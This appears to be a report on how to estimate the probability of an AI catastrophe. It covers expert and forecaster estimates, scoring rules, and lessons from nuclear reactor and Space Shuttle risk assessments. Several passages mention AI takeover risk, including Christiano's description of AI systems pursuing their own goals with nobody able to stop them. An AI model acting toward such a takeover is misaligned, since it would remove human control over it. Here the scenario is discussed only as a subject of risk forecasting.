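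ARC's larger aim is to calculate the chance of catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without having to see any catastrophic behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If researchers can show from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion billion, and they can estimate it with about three million samples instead of the billion billion or so that ordinary sampling would need. An estimate this low would be enough for the service with a billion queries a day. Like the estimate for three safeguards, it depends on independence, but here researchers would have to derive the independence from the model instead of assuming it.

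They are a long way from doing this for a real system. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that such a calculation can beat sampling for simple networks, but only on average over random weights and as the network becomes very wide. Training makes a model's weights far from random, and dangerous behaviour would be part of the structure that training adds. A researcher at ARC writes, about describing that kind of structure, that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

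## Whether expert judgment can supply the probability of an AI catastrophe

Risk analysis of superhuman AI needs inputs that nobody has measured, and testing can't confirm failure rates as low as strict targets require. Any figure for the chance of catastrophe therefore comes largely from judgment. Many AI researchers have given such a figure, which they call their p(doom), ranging from less than one in a million to almost certain.

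The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and don't object to forecasting as an academic activity. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, which a forecaster who can't explain a number can't provide.

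### Precedent, theory and guesses

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that analysts could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps estimate how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

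Even plentiful data on smaller disasters may not help estimate the chance of a much larger one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend in a database of over 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the data cover only about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

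Theory can sometimes supply a probability when there are too few past cases to count. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments respond.

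Without precedent or theory to base it on, an expert's probability of an AI catastrophe is only a degree of belief, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities guesses. A forecaster who had a model would still have to guess the chance that the model was wrong.

### The tournament of 2022

The best evidence about these guesses comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute discusses in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute brought together 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants exchanged arguments for months, and the organisers offered money for persuading others.

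One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, the 75th percentile was 1%, and the 25th was too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph.

Few participants changed their minds, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would. The researchers think participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone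 else was. Some participants said few people changed their minds because, after months of work, they had little energy left to argue in comment threads.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high because of who makes them. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament gives this some support, at least for the experts. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that gives a lot of attention to such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But selection can also lower forecasts. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worried,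 or worried people may be more likely to learn about them.

The form of the question can matter more than the choice of expert. The organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the numbers a question brings to mind. If the target is one in a million, the first median is 20,000 times too high and the second is well within the target. Experts who have thought about the question for years are probably harder to sway, but the organisers didn't run this test on them.

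### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster who can't explain a figure might still earn trust through a good record. Two common ways to score a record are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the Brier score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, here ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36, and higher is better.

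Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score can detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the true probability each time. G never reports less than 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. The test is how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score.

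Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. The two differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below ε, and there G's expected loss is of the order of ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gaps are about

logarithmic: ε × ε = ε² = 1 in 10,000

Brier: ε × ε² = ε³ = 1 in a million

Luck moves the scores by far more than this gap. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish the gap from luck grows with one over the square of the gap. For ε = 0.01, that is about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts, for the logarithmic score and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

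This conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck in their scores then comes from which events occur on each list. If both forecast the same events, that luck largely cancels, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. If all the questions concerned events rarer than 1%, about a thousand would be enough.

A simpler check, which needs no scores, is to count how many of the events happen. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be less than 5%.

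But checking a forecaster's calibration at low probabilities is as demanding as software testing. Confirming that one-in-a-million estimates are neither too high nor too low would take millions of resolved questions, and those questions would have to resemble an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record wouldn't make the announcement believable. Their objection to relying on a record from unrelated questions holds without this thought experiment, and it is much harder to answer than the thought experiment itself.

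Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinitely bad score if it happens. An uncertain forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the plausible values, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people mean by a belief. But a reliability target should apply to the mean, so in this respect the scoring rule encourages forecasters to report the right number.

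### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt found the same kind of error in both groups.

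The other results don't support the conclusion that the experts were also closer to the truth about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and their accuracy over all 38 questions was nearly identical. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will improve quickly can still be wrong about its consequences.

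Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, but the combined forecasts still didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining forecasts would help with extinction, because forecasters may share the same biases. Their doubt is consistent with the improvement, since combining forecasts removes mistakes that differ from person to person and leaves the ones that everybody makes.

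More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will provide more evidence about who understands the pace of AI, but still little about the chance of disaster.

### The case for stating a figure

Molly Hickman, who has worked for Metaculus and on the tournament, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, but in vaguer words. Forecasters can also forecast events that have no obvious reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still publishing articles arguing that Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began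 on 24 February.

Hickman also argued that numbers show where people disagree. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in 1,000. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in 1,000 implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today. The mistake supports her case for using numbers, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible.

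Numbers don't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection, that the unreliability of risk estimates also weakens their own case. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They answer part of the objection by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the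 risk is high.

The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that companies may develop AI unless a government can justify stopping them. A numeric reliability target instead requires the developer to show that the risk is low enough. Their critique then counts against the developer, because if expert judgment can't establish that the risk is 10%, it also can't establish that the risk is below one in a million.

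### Whether precise forecasts are better forecasts

There is good evidence that precise probabilities contain information in ordinary forecasting. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Rounding the forecasts into broad bands, like those that intelligence analysts express with words such as "likely", consistently made them less accurate. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities or on questions that resolved quickly.

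Vague words can have serious consequences. Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the plan's chances as "fair", which the White House understood more favourably than they meant it. Friedman and colleagues cite an account in which General Gray, who had worked on the assessment, was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

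The finding counts against the claim that a unique event, such as an AI catastrophe, can't have a useful probability, because every question about world politics is unique in some way. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) make a similar case. But the finding is weak evidence that forecasters can estimate tiny probabilities, because the forecasts concerned only several hundred questions, far too few to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-100,000 event.

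Brier scores also barely penalize errors in very small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 62%, a forecaster who rounds it to 75% adds (0.13)² ≈ 0.017 to their expected Brier score. A forecaster who rounds one in a million up to one in 1,000 adds only about 0.000001, a penalty roughly 17,000 times smaller. Yet the second forecaster is wrong by a factor of 1,000, which is enough to change whether a system meets its target.

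Experts' precise probability estimates are more useful for likelier, nearer events, such as whether a company will skip a planned safety test or whether a model will pass a given benchmark within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves approve of forecasting milestones such as benchmark results. Such forecasts could supply some inputs to a risk model, but they can't give the probability that people would lose control of a system unlike any that exists.

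### Estimates in 2026

People close to the technology have recently given much higher figures than the tournament did. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He considers the risk from existing models low (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*) but is concerned about future systems that improve themselves. He also said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

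In November Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, described the chance of an AI takeover as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year on the current path.

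The two estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different events. Spread evenly, Christiano's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, ten times Hubinger's minimum. But Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone, while Christiano was talking about an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying this means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and nobody could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but people could survive a takeover, so it is a broader event than extinction.

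Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of AI doom at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The same article reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction by "doom", and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

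Language models agree with one another about the risk of an AI catastrophe far more than AI researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

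This agreement adds very little evidence. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, and thinks the answers probably echo published human estimates that the models saw in training. The 241 answers are therefore far from independent. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. This could be because they understand something about their own abilities, but Kauk's data can't rule out differences in training as the cause.

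| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (median) | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None stated | 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 (median) | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None stated | 10% |
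| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

The rising figures might reflect the rapid progress of AI since 2022, but they don't establish a trend, because they come from different people and cover different events and periods. The estimates also rest on different assumptions about human behaviour, since most people who give a p(doom) include their guess about whether companies and governments will act in time. A low figure may therefore reflect a belief that the technology is safe or that people will take the danger seriously. If people relax because the figure is low, they could make it wrong.

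### Averaging people who disagree

A regulator who can't tell which forecasters are right might average them. Suppose the regulator gives a weight w to the AI experts' 3% and the rest to someone who is certain that the risk is zero. The average is

0.03 × w

which is below one in a million only if w is less than about 1 in 30,000. A regulator who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the experts are right gets 0.03%, or 300 times the target. So a wide spread of opinion doesn't show that the risk is high, but it makes it very hard for anyone who takes both sides seriously to believe that a strict target has been met.

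Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a baseless 3% deserves no weight. By their own argument, though, the confident zero has no better basis.

The more serious difficulty is that the highest estimates dominate this average, just as the highest values dominate the mean of a calculated risk. If the regulator gave Yampolskiy's 99.99% a weight of only 1%, it would add one percentage point to the average, more than twice the superforecasters' whole estimate. A regulator would have to decide whose judgment counts before seeing the estimates, or anyone could raise the average by giving a high enough number.

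## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: predicted and actual accident rates

People can check accident estimates for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle against events, but nobody can yet do this for estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In 1975 engineers estimated how often reactors would melt down, and in the early 1980s NASA managers stated how often they expected to lose a Shuttle. Reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011.

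### The reactor estimate of 1975

The first official estimate of reactor accident risk came from expert judgment. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident in which a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

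In 1972 the commission started a proper calculation, which its successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 people on it for three years. American reactors of the type they studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule for failure-free tests, that record showed only that the meltdown rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

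The team therefore used event trees and fault trees, with failure rates for pumps, pipes, valves and operators. They put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by 1980, this meant about one meltdown every 200 years. They thought their probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five.

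According to the study's summary, 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people, the same as the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American town or city. But the study's comparisons with other dangers counted only people who died soon after the accident. The summary also estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, or several thousand in all, since most would appear over a few decades.

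### The Lewis review

Some experts had opposed the calculation from the start. Downer (2013) recounts in *Disowning Fukushima* that Brookhaven National Laboratory, the commission's preferred contractor, thought it "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data. The commission gave the work to others.

In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team hadn't accounted for operators' ability to improvise, as a crew did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this omission raised the estimate. The team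 had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures and might have missed some accidents, which would have lowered it. The reviewers were certain that the stated margin of error was much too narrow, but they couldn't say by how much.

They accepted expert judgment as an input if the experts had long experience with the system. Their example was horse racing, where the final odds closely match the results over many races. Where there was too little data, they wanted analysts to map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond rough bounds.

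One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. An AI developer that has to meet a strict numeric target must show the same thing about the risk from its system.

The nuclear industry thought the figure overstated the risk. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, consultants at Science Applications concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the NRC accepted the reviewers' criticism and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

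### Three Mile Island and the safety goals

Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC was neglecting the most useful part of the study. Rasmussen's team had identified human error, small leaks, and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down as important causes of meltdowns. The reviewers wrote in September 1978 that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these causes enough priority.

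On 28 March 1979, all three occurred together at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A fault in the water supply shut the reactor down. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

With 50 to 70 American reactors running, the 1975 estimate implied about a 1% chance of a meltdown in the three and a half years after the study. The one meltdown in that period, at Three Mile Island, is weak evidence against the estimate, and it killed nobody directly, as Rasmussen's team had predicted for a typical meltdown. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, observe that the accident became a meltdown mainly because the control room's instruments didn't let operators diagnose the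 problem, a possibility the study had left out.

The study had therefore ranked the dangers well enough to be useful, even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. Before the accident, people had paid more attention to that estimate. The NRC's own history acknowledges that the study's summary presented the low probabilities more confidently than the uncertainty justified.

In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl disaster, the NRC adopted numeric safety goals, including the 0.1% limit on the extra risk of death for people living near a plant. Analysts must compare the mean risk estimate with these goals. In the successor to the 1975 study, the NRC warned readers to treat any core-damage figure below 1 in 100,000 a year with caution, because analysts might still have left out some events.

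The goals limit deaths, so they omit much of the harm a meltdown can do. Radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan killed few people, if any, but more than 100,000 had to leave their homes.

### Counting the meltdowns

Benjamin and colleagues counted three commercial core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years by 2014. There have been none since, and with a little over 400 reactors running, total operating time has grown to roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

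Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the total is either three accidents or five melted reactors. Five is the relevant count for estimating how many reactors will melt, and three for estimating how often a disaster will happen somewhere. The counts differ because a single tsunami cut off the cooling at all three Fukushima reactors. Multiplying an estimate for one reactor by the number of reactors doesn't show the effect of a common cause like this.

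People also disagree about whether to count Chernobyl. Its reactor was a Soviet design that the 1975 study didn't cover, and Western analysts often leave it out. A broader count might add accidents in which a small part of the fuel melted, such as those at the Fermi plant near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

| What someone counts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
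|---|---|---|
| Three accidents worldwide | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times higher |
| Five melted reactors worldwide | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times higher |
| Two accidents, without Chernobyl | 1 in 10,000 | 2 times higher |
| Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 US reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
| Two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times higher |

Benjamin and colleagues use the last row to argue that the danger was greater in the early years. But stopping the count soon after an accident exaggerates the rate, and the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since then include only one accident.

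Every rate in the table is above the 1975 estimate, but the evidence against the estimate is weaker than it looks. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there would still be an 8% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000, so half a century of operation worldwide has narrowed the rate only to within a factor of 14.

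The accident record is strong evidence against later, more confident figures. Downer reports that before 2011 people often put the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If that were the average for the world's reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents by now would be about 1 in 900. The French manufacturer Areva gave a figure of one core-damage accident per reactor in 1.6 million years for its newer design. Verifying that figure at 95% confidence would require 400 reactors of that design to run for 12,000 years without such an accident.

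Benjamin and colleagues defend the 1975 analysis differently. They count only Fukushima as an accident of a kind that analysts already understood. Three Mile Island depended on instruments that the study ignored, and Chernobyl on operators' mistakes that no analysis then covered. One accident of a known type in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000. This argument is plausible, but it classifies the accidents in hindsight and rests on a single event. The accidents that analysts left out also matter as much as the others to people living near a reactor.

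### How estimates survive accidents

Downer, a sociologist of technology, asks why people still trust reactor risk calculations after several meltdowns. He identifies four common ways people explain an accident without giving up the calculations, and responds to each.

- The disaster was worse than anything the plant was supposed to withstand, so the calculation was correct as far as it went. Downer replies that deciding what a plant must withstand is part of assessing its risk.
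- The plant was unusual. Commentators described Fukushima as an old design in a country with weak regulators. Downer points out that the design was American, that 23 plants in the US still used it, and that regulators there had repeatedly reviewed it and declared it safe. Three years before Chernobyl, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency had called an accident like Three Mile Island "practically impossible" in a reactor of the Chernobyl type.
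- People broke the rules. Downer answers that people always break some rules, and that no set of rules covers every situation. A calculation that assumes perfect obedience is wrong in the same way as one that underestimates earthquakes.
- Engineers have found the mistake and fixed it. Downer agrees that assessments improve after accidents, but says nobody can know how many mistakes remain.

Defenders of the method have a good answer in the case of Fukushima. The tsunami was about 15 metres high, and the backup generators it flooded stood about 10 metres above sea level. With better flood data, a fault tree would have shown that a single wave could disable the generators. Downer quotes a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which concluded that the accident was preventable and revealed no unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. On this view, the accident resulted from an old plant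 and outdated flood data rather than a flaw in the method.

That is a fair defence of fault trees, but not of the published figures, which depended on the flood data as well as the method. The mistake wasn't confined to Japan. Downer notes that when the NRC reviewed its own assessments after the accident, it found that they gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators.

Downer accepts that one failure need not refute a theory. Someone who measures the boiling point of water as 98 degrees should suspect the thermometer first. The problem is explaining every failure this way. Someone might be 90% sure that the rate of meltdowns is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and give the other 10% to a rate of 1 in 5,000. Three accidents are 8,000 times more likely at the higher rate, but the years without accidents are about 45 times more likely at the lower one. The whole record of 20,000 reactor-years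 is therefore about 180 times more likely at the higher rate, and confidence in the lower rate should drop from 90% to about 5%.

If the same person dismisses all three accidents as exceptions but still counts the accident-free years, confidence in the lower rate instead rises above 99%. Some exceptions are justified. Chernobyl's design was different, for example, but anyone who excludes that accident should also exclude the accident-free years of reactors that shared the design. AI developers could face the same temptation, since they can attribute each incident to a model they have already replaced. A regulator could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which incidents will count against an estimate.

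### One in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared opinions within NASA about the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

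The managers did not base their figure on past flights. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that 1 in 100 might be possible with special care. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials replied that this record came from rockets without crews and that, because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0."

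Feynman asked whether NASA's statement that the probability of mission success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. On the second reading, the figure was a target rather than an estimate. NASA's managers seem to have treated the need for a very safe vehicle as a reason to believe that they had one.

Benjamin and colleagues list other estimates, including one by Wiggins of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 and one by Weatherwax of 1 in 35. In February 2003 NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch, and hot gas entered the hole during re-entry. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 68. For each estimate, the table gives the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights if that estimate had been correct for every flight.

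| Estimate of the risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins, 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins, 1 in 1,000 | about 0.8% |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Weatherwax, 1 in 35 | 90% |

NASA managers' estimate of the Shuttle's accident rate was about 1,500 times lower than the observed rate, while the 1975 reactor estimate by Rasmussen's team was three to five times lower. The team had broken the reactor into parts and used failure data for each, whereas the managers had set aside the most relevant data they had.

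NASA officials also let their standards slip when flights raised doubts. The rubber seals in the booster joints weren't supposed to erode, but on some flights they did. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the design has failed. NASA at first required two sample main engines to run for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later let some turbine blades run for as long as it had taken cracks to appear in a test, and no longer counted a cracked blade as a failure unless it broke completely.

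### Why NASA gave up risk analysis and came back to it

NASA had used PRA in the 1960s. During the Apollo programme, an analysis put the chance of a successful Moon landing and return below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm, and ended the work. Apollo then succeeded in six of its seven attempts to land. We can't tell from the record whether the forecast was much too pessimistic or the fear of failure made engineers more careful.

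For the Shuttle, NASA relied on a list of critical items, meaning single parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe this approach as qualitative and focused on independent failures of individual components. Such a list doesn't show which of hundreds of items is most dangerous or how smaller problems might combine. It also provided no calculated total risk to compare with the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

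After the *Challenger* accident, the investigating commission asked for an independent audit, which a National Research Council committee carried out over 14 months from September 1986. In its report, the committee proposed that NASA express its confidence in the Shuttle as a curve over possible rates of loss. A wide curve would have shown managers how uncertain the rate was, which a single figure such as 1 in 100,000 had concealed.

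NASA gradually took up PRA again, but its early results were still too optimistic. A limited assessment in 1998 put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 234. Analysts did not treat debris as one of the main dangers until it destroyed *Columbia* five years later. A full assessment after that accident put the risk between 1 in 161 and 1 in 90.

### The risk on the first flights

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), by a NASA analyst, used the final version of the risk model, which included what NASA had learned in 30 years, to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimate for the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12. A newspaper account quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. By these estimates, even the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was about eight to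 eleven times too low.

These estimates also come from a model. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 without a loss was about 12%, or about 7% using the newspaper's figures. Either NASA was lucky for five years or the later estimates are somewhat too high.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because successful flights didn't lead NASA to fix the main dangers. It fell substantially only after the two accidents, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. It also rose at times. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this unexpectedly led to more debris strikes and raised the total risk by about 80%. A safety estimate can therefore become wrong after a change that seems to have little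 to do with safety.

Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that other new rockets also fail much more often than PRA predicts, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, whose early faults engineers have already removed. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the gap by comparing the total risk at the start of a programme with the part of it that came from known dangers.

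For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, built under less pressure, it was about three times. The American Delta had almost no gap between the two because its builders started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. For reactors, the estimated total was four to ten times what the 1975 study predicted. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that risk estimates for hurried, novel systems need a larger correction. Several competing AI companies are building such systems.

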